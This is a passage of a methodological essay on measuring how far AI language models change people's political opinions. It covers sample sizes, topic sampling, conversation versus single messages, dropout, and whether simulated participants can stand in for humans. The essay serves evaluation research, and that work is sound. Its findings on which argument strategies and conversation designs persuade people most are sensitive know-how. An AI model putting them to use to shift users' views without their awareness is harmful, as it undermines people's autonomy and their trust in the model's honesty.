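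The last row is for a benchmark that tests whether one model is better than another at matching arguments to people's values. This would require comparing eight groups across 50,000 conversations, and few developers would pay for that many.

The required sample size depends on how the matching effect is defined. With equal numbers of both kinds of reader, the average gap between matched and mismatched people is half the interaction, and its standard error is also half as large. A 2-point advantage for matched messages is therefore equivalent to a 4-point interaction, and 3,140 people would be enough to detect it. A researcher who plans for "a 2-point matching effect" without specifying whether it is the average gap or the interaction could recruit a quarter of the people needed, or four times as many as needed.

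An interaction can be larger than the overall effect. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman gives the example of a treatment that has an effect of 40 in one group and none in the other. The average effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, so both need the same sample size. The 2015 military-spending experiment, in which the choice of article made a difference only to liberals, appeared to fit this pattern. Researchers who relied on that result would plan a fairly small experiment, but the later replications suggest that the interaction is usually much smaller.

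Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives an intermediate example in which a moderator reduces an effect by 70%. If the original two-group study had 100 participants, a four-group study needs 800 to detect the reduction with the same power.

Most moral-reframing experiments were far too small by this standard. Jansson and Strimling's matching effect was equivalent to an interaction of about 5 points on a 0–100 scale. With a residual standard deviation of 20, an experiment on 300 people would detect such an interaction about one time in five, and 80% power would require about 2,000 people. These figures assume two ideological groups of equal size. A regression on the full ideology scale can need somewhat fewer participants.

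Low power also makes statistically significant results misleading. Gelman shows that an experiment with 80% power to detect an overall effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. When the interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

### Issues are a sample too

Adding participants makes an estimate more precise for the issues tested, but it can't show what would happen on other issues. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, run in November 2025, some participants opposed a policy and talked to a model that argued for it. The table shows how far each model moved these participants on a five-point scale.

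| | In-state tuition | Higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Claude came first and GPT-5 third on tuition, and they swapped places on the minimum wage. Claude's lead on tuition is well beyond chance, but GPT-5's lead of 0.11 on the minimum wage could be due to chance, because relatively few participants opposed raising it and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. When Chen and colleagues counted supporters instead of using the scale, Claude came first on both issues. A benchmark that used only the minimum wage and the scale would have ranked Claude third, despite its large lead on tuition.

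One solution is to sample issues the way researchers sample people. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, point out that researchers often test a general theory on a single topic, although another topic might give a different result. With topic sampling, researchers draw many topics at random from a defined list, run the same experiment on each and estimate the average effect and how much it varies across topics.

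Suppose the true gap between two models varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of τ, and the benchmark spreads its participants evenly over J issues. The standard error of the average gap is then

√(2σ²/n + τ²/J)

The first part comes from sampling people and the second from sampling issues. With 1,570 people per model, σ = 20 and τ = 2 points, the standard error is 1.58 with two issues, 0.95 with ten and 0.77 with fifty. Doubling the number of participants while keeping two issues would only reduce it from 1.58 to 1.50. Adding issues requires no extra participants, since each person still discusses just one.

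The regression has to allow for this variation:

rating after = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × rating before + u + v × model + error

For each issue, u is how far its average support differs from the overall average, and v is how far the gap between the models differs from the average gap. An analysis that includes only u, the random intercept from the previous section, assumes that one model leads another by the same amount on every issue. In the contests with human experts, the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 points on one issue to 9.6 on another. Chance explains part of that range, but a researcher who had tested only one of the ten issues could have reported either figure.

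Chen and colleagues let effects vary across the four estimates, one for each side of each issue, when they combined their November results. The standard error of Claude's average effect on the share of supporters was 0.051. It would have been about 0.011 if they had assumed that the effect was the same in all four.

The models can still be ranked. Claude averaged 0.187 and Grok 0.118, and treating these averages as independent gives an interval for the gap of about −0.05 to 0.18. But an issue on which people are easy to persuade raises both models' scores, so much of the variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, as does the variation in the placebo group. Claude led Grok in all four comparisons, by 0.022, 0.060, 0.068 and 0.123, and a simple interval based on these gaps runs from 0.002 to 0.135. However, four comparisons on two issues are weak evidence of how the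 models would compare on other issues, such as health care.

Instructions and messages need sampling for the same reason. In November, GPT-5 had the highest average effect of the four models with the plain instruction to persuade (0.204) but the lowest with the information instructions (0.110). Claude rose from 0.174 to 0.203 with the information instructions and ranked first. Although each person gets different replies, all the replies depend on the same instructions. A benchmark should therefore use several versions of its instructions and assign them at random, as it should with human-made messages.

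### Seven studies that don't add up

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines estimates from experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders and had appeared by May 2025. Seven studies with 17,422 participants met its criteria and provided 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. These figures are in Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

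On its own, this average suggests that models and people are equally persuasive, but 76% of the variation between the estimates goes beyond what chance would produce (I² = 76%). The studies measured different things: one recorded whether people taking a quiz followed the persuader's advice, others measured attitudes on a five-point or 101-point scale, and one asked people to rate how effective a message seemed. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the formats from a single message of under 200 words to a long conversation. Dividing each result by its standard deviation puts them all in the same unit, but a rating of a vaccination message still measures something different from a change of opinion about immigration.

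The researchers tried to explain the variation using three moderators, model family, format and subject. None was significant on its own, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies and reduced I² to 36%. However, the combined analysis fitted six coefficients to only 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise.

Some of the results look like noise. GPT-3 models came out 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than GPT-4 models, although they had looked slightly less persuasive when the researchers considered model family alone. The estimated disadvantage of single messages compared with conversations grew from 0.05 to 0.49. More studies would help, but if each new one also differs in model, format, subject and outcome, it will be hard to tell which difference matters.

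The average is also weak evidence about current models. In later contests, Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and a single scale, and the AI systems beat elite debaters by several points.

### What to report

None of the seven studies reported a standardised effect, so the researchers calculated the effects from averages, standard deviations and test results. They left out four more studies because they couldn't get the necessary figures, even after writing to the authors. Publishing a short table for every model would prevent this. The example entries continue the invented experiment from the start of this section.

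| What to report | Example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed in each group | Model 400, placebo 400 | Weight the result in a meta-analysis |
| Mean and standard deviation before | Model 44 (25), placebo 46 (25) | Check whether the groups started equal |
| Mean and standard deviation after | Model 54 (25), placebo 46 (25) | Calculate any effect size they prefer |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.80 | Plan the size of the next experiment |
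| Adjusted effect and interval | 9.6 points (7.5 to 11.7) | Compare models on the main score |
| Standardised effect and its divisor | 0.38, using the placebo group's standard deviation after | Compare with experiments on other scales |
| Share above the cut-off | Model 56%, placebo 44%, cut-off 50 | Explain the result to the public |
| Gap to each other model | 2.1 points above Model B (0.0 to 4.2), compared directly | Judge the ranking |
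| Number of issues and variation between them | 10 issues, gap varies by 2 points | Judge whether the ranking would hold elsewhere |
| Effect of the reference message | 4.0 points (1.9 to 6.1) | Compare with other rounds |

An anonymised file with one row per participant would be even better than this table, because readers could then make comparisons the researchers hadn't thought of.

### Comparing models across rounds

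Developers release models months apart, so a benchmark will often have to compare a new model with one tested in an earlier round. It can measure each model's score against the placebo group from the same round, then subtract the old score from the new one. Alternatively, it can anchor the scores by expressing each one relative to a reference message included in both rounds.

Anchoring requires an assumption about how the participants changed. The tuition advertisement that Chen's teams showed in both March and August 2025 gives three answers to the question of how much the models improved:

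- If the models' scores against the placebo are directly comparable, there was no improvement, since the score was 20.3 points in both rounds.
- If the August participants were harder to persuade by a fixed number of points, the models improved by 5.6 points, because that is how much the advertisement's effect fell.
- If they were harder to persuade by a fixed proportion, the August score is equivalent to 20.3 × 19.1 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 28.7 points in March, an improvement of 8.4.

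One reference message isn't enough to tell which assumption is right, but several of different strengths would help. If they all lost about 5 points, the fixed-number assumption would fit, and if they all lost about 30% of their effect, the proportional one would.

Subtracting the reference message's effect is as precise as subtracting the old score from the new one if all the groups are the same size, because both comparisons include the chance variation of four groups. A direct comparison within one round involves only two groups, so detecting the same gap between rounds takes twice as many people in each group, or about 3,140 per group for a 2-point gap in the earlier example.

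Differences between runs can matter even within a single project. Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters trailed the AI by 4.6 points when compared with its average over three experiments, but by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. That 1.4-point discrepancy is as large as many differences between models.

The best anchor is an old model retested beside the new one, so that researchers can compare the two directly with the same participants, issues and instructions. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both August and November, but in November it argued only with people who disagreed with it. Its effect on the share of people opposed to a higher minimum wage fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percentage points, while its effect on the five-point scale rose from 0.46 to 0.56. Anchoring to Grok would have adjusted the new models' scores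 upwards on the first measure and downwards on the second.

An anchor model also has to stay the same, but developers update and retire the models they offer online. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a model with publicly downloadable weights, keeping a copy, and running it with the same settings in every round.

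## Why a conversation is a different treatment from a message

In a conversation, the researcher assigns only the model's instructions. From the participant's first reply onwards, the words, length, moral frame and number of claims all depend partly on the participant, so conversations differ even if the model never changes.

The average treatment effect is still valid. If software randomly assigns people to talk to a model instructed to argue from fairness or to a placebo group, the difference between the groups measures the effect of those instructions. It doesn't measure the effect of fairness arguments, because the conversations may have contained other arguments as well.

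Leaving out the instructions doesn't make the conversation neutral either. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the study of spoken conversations about feminism, people who talked with GPT-4o changed their opinions significantly more than people who recorded their own views, even when the model had no stance to argue for. The shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model.

### Does conversation persuade more than a message?

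In the UK experiments on persuasion strategies, some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that each model's message moved people by about 7 points.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two American experiments from May 2024 that found no clear gain. They covered immigration (1,862 people) and politics in schools (1,819 people), and GPT-4 argued against each participant's own view in one of four ways:

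- a general message
- a message written for the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation with direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model added no arguments and asked questions to help people persuade themselves

The researchers predicted that the effects would grow in that order, but the first three moved people by similar amounts, roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest.

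A smaller Israeli experiment, reported in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), also found little difference. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, then either discussed them with a GPT-4 chatbot on Telegram or read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each. With 50 people in each group, 48 of 250 answers (19.2%) changed after the conversation and 46 of 250 (18.4%) changed after the paragraphs.

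| | UK | US | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns, average 7 turns and 9 minutes | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | As long as participants liked, on five questions |
| Static message | 200 words | One message | One paragraph per question |
| Effect of message | About 7 points | About 2.5 to 4 points | 18.4% of answers changed |
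| Effect of conversation | About 10 points | About the same as the message | 19.2% of answers changed |

The Israeli result is too imprecise to contradict the British one. Even if each person's five answers were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 8 percentage points. The experiment also had no untreated group, so some of the changes may come from people answering carelessly or having no firm view.

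Sample size may also explain part of the American result. Those experiments had about 310 people in each group, which the researchers calculated was enough to detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. The experiments should therefore have detected a gain of 3 points. But if conversation multiplies the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount, a gain of 41% to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1.0 to 2.1 points, and the experiments could easily have missed a gain in the lower half of that range.

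The newer models tested in the UK may have made better use of a conversation, but they probably wrote better messages too, and their messages had about twice the effect of GPT-4's. The choice of issues could explain this larger effect, since immigration and school politics deeply divide Americans, while Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly because initial support for them was moderate.

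The conversations had nearly the same number of turns, six in the US and an average of seven in the UK, but the British ones lasted longer and probably contained more text. The American researchers deliberately kept theirs short and told GPT-4 to argue like ordinary citizens.

I​n my reading of the three experiments, the amount of argument is the likeliest reason for the disagreement.

A nine-minute conversation takes much longer than reading a 200-word message, so the British comparison combines the effect of getting a reply with the effect of hearing more arguments. In the American experiments, GPT-4o summarised the core argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four conditions. In the Israeli experiment, a second model condensed each of the chatbot's messages before sending it. The contests with human experts are also consistent with an effect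 of hearing more arguments, since the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its messages.

Two extra groups would test whether a conversation persuades more because it contains more argument. One would read a static message as long as an average conversation, and the other would talk to a model limited to 200 words in total. If the long message did as well as the normal conversation, the quantity of argument would explain the gain. However, many online participants would skim a 1,500-word message, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of the extra text.

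In the American design, the model knew the participant's background in both kinds of conversation but not when it wrote the general message. Comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message is therefore fairer, and that comparison also showed no clear difference.

### When the frame changes halfway

Suppose a researcher tells a model to argue for high military spending in terms of fairness. The model opens by saying that a recruit from a poor town earns the same as any other recruit of that rank. The participant replies that the country can't afford the spending. The model answers that it would be unfair to close off a way for poor teenagers to get a free degree, and that the military takes up a smaller share of the economy than in the 1980s. The participant then asks what taxpayers get for the money. The model's third message is entirely about costs: cancelling half an order of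 ships makes each remaining ship more expensive, bases support thousands of local jobs, and the last round of cuts took years to reverse.

Coders who see only the model's messages could record them like this:

| Model's message | Appeals to fairness | Argues from cost | Fairness claims | Cost claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Third | No | Yes | 0 | 3 |

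Other coders, who see the whole transcript, would note that the participant brought up cost first.

A coder who had to give the whole conversation a single label could reasonably choose fairness, which appears in two of the three messages, even though only two of the six claims support the fairness argument. Reporting the codes for each turn avoids this problem. If 95% of first messages appeal to fairness but only 40% of third messages do, readers can see how far the conversations drifted.

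If this participant's support rises by 10 points, the main analysis should count the gain towards the fairness instructions. Another participant in the group who liked the opening argument might have received three messages about fairness. The group's average combines both kinds of conversation.

Instructions can also mix strategies from the start. Crabtree and colleagues, whose chatbot mostly argued from fairness regardless of people's values, told it to draw out and affirm those values, build understanding through shared values or stories, reframe the issue and suggest an action, all in about six exchanges. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would still have done much more than moral reframing.

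The software could keep the frame constant by repeating the instruction before every message and having a second model reject drafts that stray from the frame. But the persuader may then fail to answer questions. The participant who asked about taxpayers' money would hear about fairness for a third time, and might conclude that there was no good answer.

### Participants who argue back

Readers can object to an article, but the article does not change in response. In a conversation, the model can rebut a participant's objection. Objecting also makes the participant put the opposing case into words, which could weaken the model's frame, much as a competing frame did in the older framing experiments.

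Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured unspoken objections by asking people afterwards how far they agreed with statements such as "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head". Asking readers of static messages similar questions would let researchers compare resistance in the two formats. The answers are hard to interpret, though, because people who notice that they haven't changed their minds may infer that they argued back.

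A better approach is to have all participants write down their strongest objection before random assignment. The model would receive the objection in both conditions, so it could respond to it in either a single message or a conversation. The drawback is that people who have just rehearsed their case may be harder to persuade than ordinary users.

### Longer conversations are not larger doses

In the UK experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee. *DeliberationBench* likewise let people send between two and ten messages. Because participants chose how long to talk, finding that those who talked for longer changed their minds more may not show that the extra turns caused the change.

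Suppose half the participants are open-minded, talk for nine turns and move 12 points. The other half are stubborn, leave after three turns and move 4 points. Suppose too that all of this change happens in the first two turns, so the later turns have no effect. Fitting a line to these results would still give an effect of (12 − 4) ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 1.3 points per turn. The estimate can also be too low, if people who are quickly convinced leave early because they have nothing more to say.

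The American researchers removed this choice by requiring six turns from everyone. But when the length is fixed, bored participants may type "ok" until they reach the required number of turns, or close the browser. Researchers also can't tell whether a longer conversation would have been more persuasive.

Randomly assigning a maximum length can show how much extra turns add to persuasion. Suppose one group may take up to four turns and another up to ten, and anyone can leave earlier. The first group averages 3.8 turns and moves 8.0 points, while the second averages 7.2 turns and moves 9.7 points. Dividing the difference in persuasion by the difference in turns gives 1.7 ÷ 3.4 = 0.5 points per extra turn. This estimate applies to people who would have continued past the lower limit. It is valid only if the limit affects opinions solely through the number of turns, so the researcher shouldn't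 tell the model or the participant what the limit is.

### People who leave

Conversations take more effort than questionnaires, and some people give up. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, 12.2% of the conversation group left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The researchers used Lee bounds, a worst-case method, to estimate how much this difference could change the result. The method removes about 11% of the control group's answers (1 − 87.8 ÷ 98.5) to make the shares who finished equal. Removing the coldest answers towards transgender people raises the control group's average and gives the lowest plausible effect, while removing the warmest gives the highest. The unadjusted effect on warmth was 5.2 points, and the lower bound was −2.0.

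The bounds assume that anybody who would finish after a conversation would also finish without one, and they describe only people who would finish in either group. They can be wide, and a difference in dropout of about 11 percentage points was enough to make a clear effect uncertain. The bounds are much more useful when dropout is lower. In the contests with human experts, between 3.5% and 5.0% of people left without giving a final answer, and the lower bound on the AI's advantage was above zero.

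Imputation fills in the missing answers instead. The UK experiments on persuasion strategies, for example, used people's original opinions. If 12% leave and the rest move 5 points, this method counts those who left as not having moved, so the average is 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 points. But if the conversation annoyed those who left and moved them 10 points the other way, the true average is 4.4 − 0.12 × 10 = 3.2 points.

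It is better to prevent unequal dropout. The American experiments gave one control group a six-turn conversation about board games and had very little dropout. Another control group read a message about board games, and its attitudes did not differ significantly from those of the group that chatted. A cheaper placebo article might therefore be enough if attitudes were the only concern, but a placebo conversation makes dropout more equal.

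### Claims and repeated runs

Some moral frames also lead the model to use more facts than others. A researcher could equalise the number by giving the model ten approved facts and requiring it to use all ten in every conversation. But the model would then be less able to answer unexpected questions, and some facts would still suit one frame better than another.

A word limit is simpler, but it changes more than the number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the AI's replies in the contests, participants rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 7 points and their enjoyment of the conversation by 6, while their ratings of how human-like their partner seemed rose by 8.

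The same instructions can also produce replies of different quality, because models generate text partly at random. This is why selecting from a dozen possible replies made the open models in the UK experiments more persuasive. The gain averaged only 0.63 points across the commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

This variation does little harm when thousands of people each have their own conversation, because the standard error already reflects it. It matters more when a researcher generates one static message and shows it to everyone. If that message happens to be poor, conversation will look better than it should, however many people take part. Generating a new message for each reader avoids the problem.

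### Why transcripts can't show what persuaded people

With thousands of transcripts, a researcher can count moral words, facts or questions and see which are associated with larger changes of opinion. But as with the well-matched conversations in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, participants' openness to persuasion may have shaped what the model wrote. If the model gives sceptical participants lists of statistics and has cheerful conversations about shared values with friendly ones, statistics will be associated with less persuasion even if they persuade sceptics better than anything else.

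Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, report a correlation that could have arisen this way. They had GPT-5 argue with participants, mostly over four turns, in messages of no more than 300 characters. Another model then rated how much each message relied on logic, on emotion, and on credibility, for example by mentioning what a doctor had said. Across 32 conversations, GPT-5 tended to persuade participants less when it appealed more to credibility. The same pattern appeared in 750 dialogues from an earlier experiment.

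Appeals to credibility may put people off. But a model may also cite authorities when somebody doubts its facts, and people who doubt them are harder to persuade. Moore and colleagues call the analysis correlational and exploratory.

Adjusting for people's initial opinions doesn't solve this, because two people who both start at 40 can differ in how willing they are to listen. Adjusting for what participants write during the conversation creates another problem. Crabtree and colleagues, for example, adjusted for how engaged each person seemed. Engagement partly depends on what the model has already written, so the adjustment can remove some of the effect they wanted to measure.

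Comparing randomly assigned instructions gives stronger evidence. In the contests, the average number of claims in each condition explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Random assignment ensures that the participants' openness didn't produce this pattern. But the conditions also differed in who was writing, how quickly and at what length, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

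### Randomising within the conversation

A researcher who wants to know which messages persuade people can randomise the messages themselves. Before each of three messages, the software would toss a virtual coin and tell the model to argue from either fairness or cost. Participants' replies would still affect the wording, but not which argument came next. The analysis would use this regression:

rating after = b₀ + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + b₃F₃ + b₄ × rating before + error

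F₁ is +½ if the first message had to argue from fairness and −½ if it had to argue from cost. F₂ and F₃ are defined the same way for the second and third messages. The coefficient b₁ is the average effect of opening with fairness instead of cost, including any effect on the rest of the conversation. In the dialogue about military spending, the coin rather than the participant's question would have decided whether the third message was about cost.

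Each coefficient compares one half of the sample with the other. With the residual standard deviation of 20 from the previous section, 3,140 people would be enough to detect a 2-point effect at each turn. A single message probably has a smaller effect, and detecting half a point would take about 50,200 people. The conversations may also seem erratic, because the model keeps changing its argument. Switching frames no more than once, at a randomly chosen turn, would make them more coherent but allow fewer comparisons.

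Having some participants read other people's conversations would separate the effect of the words from the effect of taking part. One participant talks to the model, and another, chosen at random from people with similar initial opinions, reads the transcript. Suppose a 200-word message moves people by 6 points, a transcript by 8 and a live conversation by 10. The 2-point gap between the transcript and the conversation comes from taking part, which includes getting answers to one's own objections.

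If several strangers read each transcript, the researcher can also check whether conversations with many fairness arguments persuade people who had no influence on what was said. This removes the main problem with correlations, although those transcripts may still differ in other ways. For example, the first participant's replies may differ, and readers may change their minds because they saw that participant do so. Deleting the replies would prevent this but make some of the model's messages hard to follow. The researcher should also show readers the conversations that people abandoned, because the completed ones come from the more patient participants.

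Asking people for their opinions throughout a conversation shows when those opinions change. Moore and colleagues repeated the same 0–100 question after each message from GPT-5. Of 84 people who discussed with it whether social media make people stupid, 44 ended only about 4 points closer to the model's side. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, after moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back. These may not be two distinct kinds of people, because the researchers had set their software to find two groups and it separated people mainly by how far they moved. But if most persuasion happens this early, a short conversation could score as well as a long one.

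Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. A benchmark could measure this by asking a random half of participants for ratings during the conversation and the other half only at the end. If the final averages differ, the questions have altered the result. Asking each person once, after a randomly chosen message, would disturb the conversation less and still show how the average opinion develops, but it wouldn't show how any one person's opinion changed.

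## Simulated participants in place of people

Detecting a 2-point gap between two models takes about 3,140 people, and developers replace their models within months. A second language model can play the person being persuaded at a fraction of the cost, and a researcher can run thousands of conversations overnight. Simulated participants don't drop out, and no one is harmed if a model persuades a simulated participant to believe a conspiracy theory. The researcher can also reset the participant after each conversation, so that every model argues with the same one.

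These advantages are worth little unless simulated participants change their minds for the same arguments as real people, and by similar amounts.

### How a simulated test works

A typical test has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a persona, such as a 58-year-old conservative electrician from Ohio, and tells a model to play it.
2. The model rates a policy from 0 to 100 in that role, or the researcher assigns it a starting rating.
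3. The model being tested argues with the persona for a set number of turns.
4. The persona rates the policy again.
5. The researcher averages the change towards the persuader's side over many personas and policies.

In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) questioned each persona in several ways to get a distribution of beliefs, then measured change as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after the argument. The divergence is zero if nothing changed and grows as the distributions differ more. It has no direction, so a persona that moved away from the persuader's position would also raise the score. Roy writes that human participants would have been ideal, but time and resources ruled them out.

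Newer benchmarks are designed to make the personas more individual. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), for example, uses personalised simulated targets. xAI's codeword game also uses a model as the target, but it doesn't measure opinion change.

### Debates scored by rules

Some automated tests don't measure attitudes. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues ran 192 debates about British government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Software enforced formal rules about which replies were allowed, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater.

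The AI systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the ranking by debate results, students held five of the top ten places, including first. The two rankings differed on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about 50% expected for two unrelated rankings.

Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing logically. But each model in effect decided whether it had lost, so the debate results also depend on how readily it concedes, as the researchers acknowledge. A model trained to be agreeable would lose more often, however good its arguments were. Neither ranking measures persuasion as attitude change, because nobody rated their own opinion before and after.

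### A persuader that only repeats the claim

Moore and colleagues simulated changing beliefs and compared three kinds of simulated target. The first was a language model told to play a person, and the second also had a map of related beliefs in its instructions. The third stored its beliefs as linked probabilities in a Bayesian network. For example, a higher probability that short videos reduce attention spans would raise the probability that social media make people stupid. In this third version, a language model picked out the claims in each message, a fixed rule updated the probabilities, and the language model then wrote the reply.

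Five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, argued with each target, as did a simple program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. The program ranked second of six against the plain language model, first against the one with the belief map, and last against the Bayesian target. In one dialogue with the program, the plain model's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 to 92 out of 100, while it stayed at 3 against GPT-5.

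The language-model targets were also much easier to move in one direction than the other. One target moved from 1 to 93 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but when it started at 99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it didn't move.

The researchers didn't test the six persuaders on people, so these results don't establish that the Bayesian target ranks the models correctly. They did compare the three targets with 76 people on one issue, and each target came about as close to a real person's final beliefs as another person with similar starting beliefs did. A simulation can therefore pass a check that looks reasonable and still be swayed by a repeated sentence.

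### The same chatbot with real and simulated people

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) ran the same experiment on about 1,200 Americans, 1,200 simulations based on those Americans' characteristics, and 1,200 simulations with invented profiles. Each participant either read a statement about climate change and plastic use or talked to a chatbot for five rounds. The messages used one of four strategies, including an appeal to moral foundations.

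The table shows average changes as a percentage of each scale.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulations of those people | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The simulations based on real people exaggerated the change in policy support by a factor of about 3.5 and the change in intentions by a factor of about 16. The human changes are so small that these ratios are imprecise, but they suggest that no single correction factor would work for every outcome. A short conversation can't change how much plastic somebody has already used, yet the last row shows that simulated participants reported having used much less after one, perhaps because that was the more respectable answer. A benchmark could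 include a question like this to test its simulations.

Doudkin and colleagues chose their four strategies by running 15,000 simulated interactions, which led them to drop scientific information. In the later UK experiments on persuasion strategies, information worked best on people. Those experiments covered different issues and outcomes, so the simulations may have been right about plastic. But a researcher who screens strategies this way risks discarding the best one before testing it on people.

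### What a simulated score has to match

Before using a simulated score in place of a human one, researchers should run both tests with the same persuading models, issues and instructions. The results need to agree in four respects.

| What has to agree | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Average effects | Plot human effects against simulated ones. The points should lie near a line through zero with a slope of 1. |
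| Ranking of models | Where the human test clearly separates two models, the simulated gap should have the same sign and a similar size. |
| Differences between groups | The interactions should match, such as the one between moral frame and ideology. |
| Dialogue length | Raising the limit from four turns to ten should add the same number of points. |

The check should include only models and issues that were not used to tune the simulation, because otherwise the simulation might just fit old results.

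The evidence on average effects is fairly encouraging. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. Correlations were lower in a separate set of 15 megastudies, but about as high as those for expert forecasters' predictions.

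But Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't measure this difference in size.

Standardised effects can be even less accurate, because simulated participants give answers that are too similar. If simulated people move by the same 5 points as real ones, but their answers have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 25, the standardised effect is 1.0 instead of 0.2. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes this lack of variety to the training that turns language models into assistants. Four leading models each correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the effects that were absent in people, while Chiron, a model built to simulate human behaviour, identified 14.

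Simulated participants also respond to different arguments than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the replies that succeed. Eight models played the original posters and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had succeeded and one that had failed. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the failed replies, while GLM-4.7 rejected more than 60% of the successful ones.

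Predicting one person's reaction to one reply is harder than predicting an average, where random errors would cancel out. But some of the models' errors were systematic. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. A benchmark using these models as participants could give the highest score to a persuader whose arguments fail to persuade people.

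The choice of target may also matter more than the choice of persuader. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) reports an experiment in which eight models tried to change each other's decisions in morally ambiguous scenarios. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Even a simulation's agreement with a human ranking is weak evidence if the ranking is short. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a simulation that ranked them at random would match the human order about 4% of the time.

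Differences between groups seem harder to simulate than average effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) likewise found that models often got the direction of an effect right, but its size and its variation between people depended on the model.

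Huang and colleagues found that models changed their decisions slightly more often as conversations grew from two turns to ten, except for the smallest model, which drifted out of its role. They didn't also vary the length for people, which a benchmark would need to do.

These checks are needed even when the simulated answers are realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The similarity between simulated and human answers was a poor predictor of how accurately the models estimated treatment effects. Choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimates worse.

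### Simulated conservatives

A simulation of moral reframing can go wrong because the model has learned the theory. Its training text probably includes many articles describing conservatives as caring about loyalty, authority and purity. A model told to play a conservative may respond to appeals to those values because of these articles, even though several human replications found no such effect. Publication bias makes this worse by keeping failed experiments out of the training text.

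Partisan personas seem to make models exaggerate partisanship. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on real political messages and found that giving them a partisan persona made their endorsements more polarised, particularly for messages that used persuasion techniques. This evidence is indirect because persuasion techniques are not the same as moral frames.

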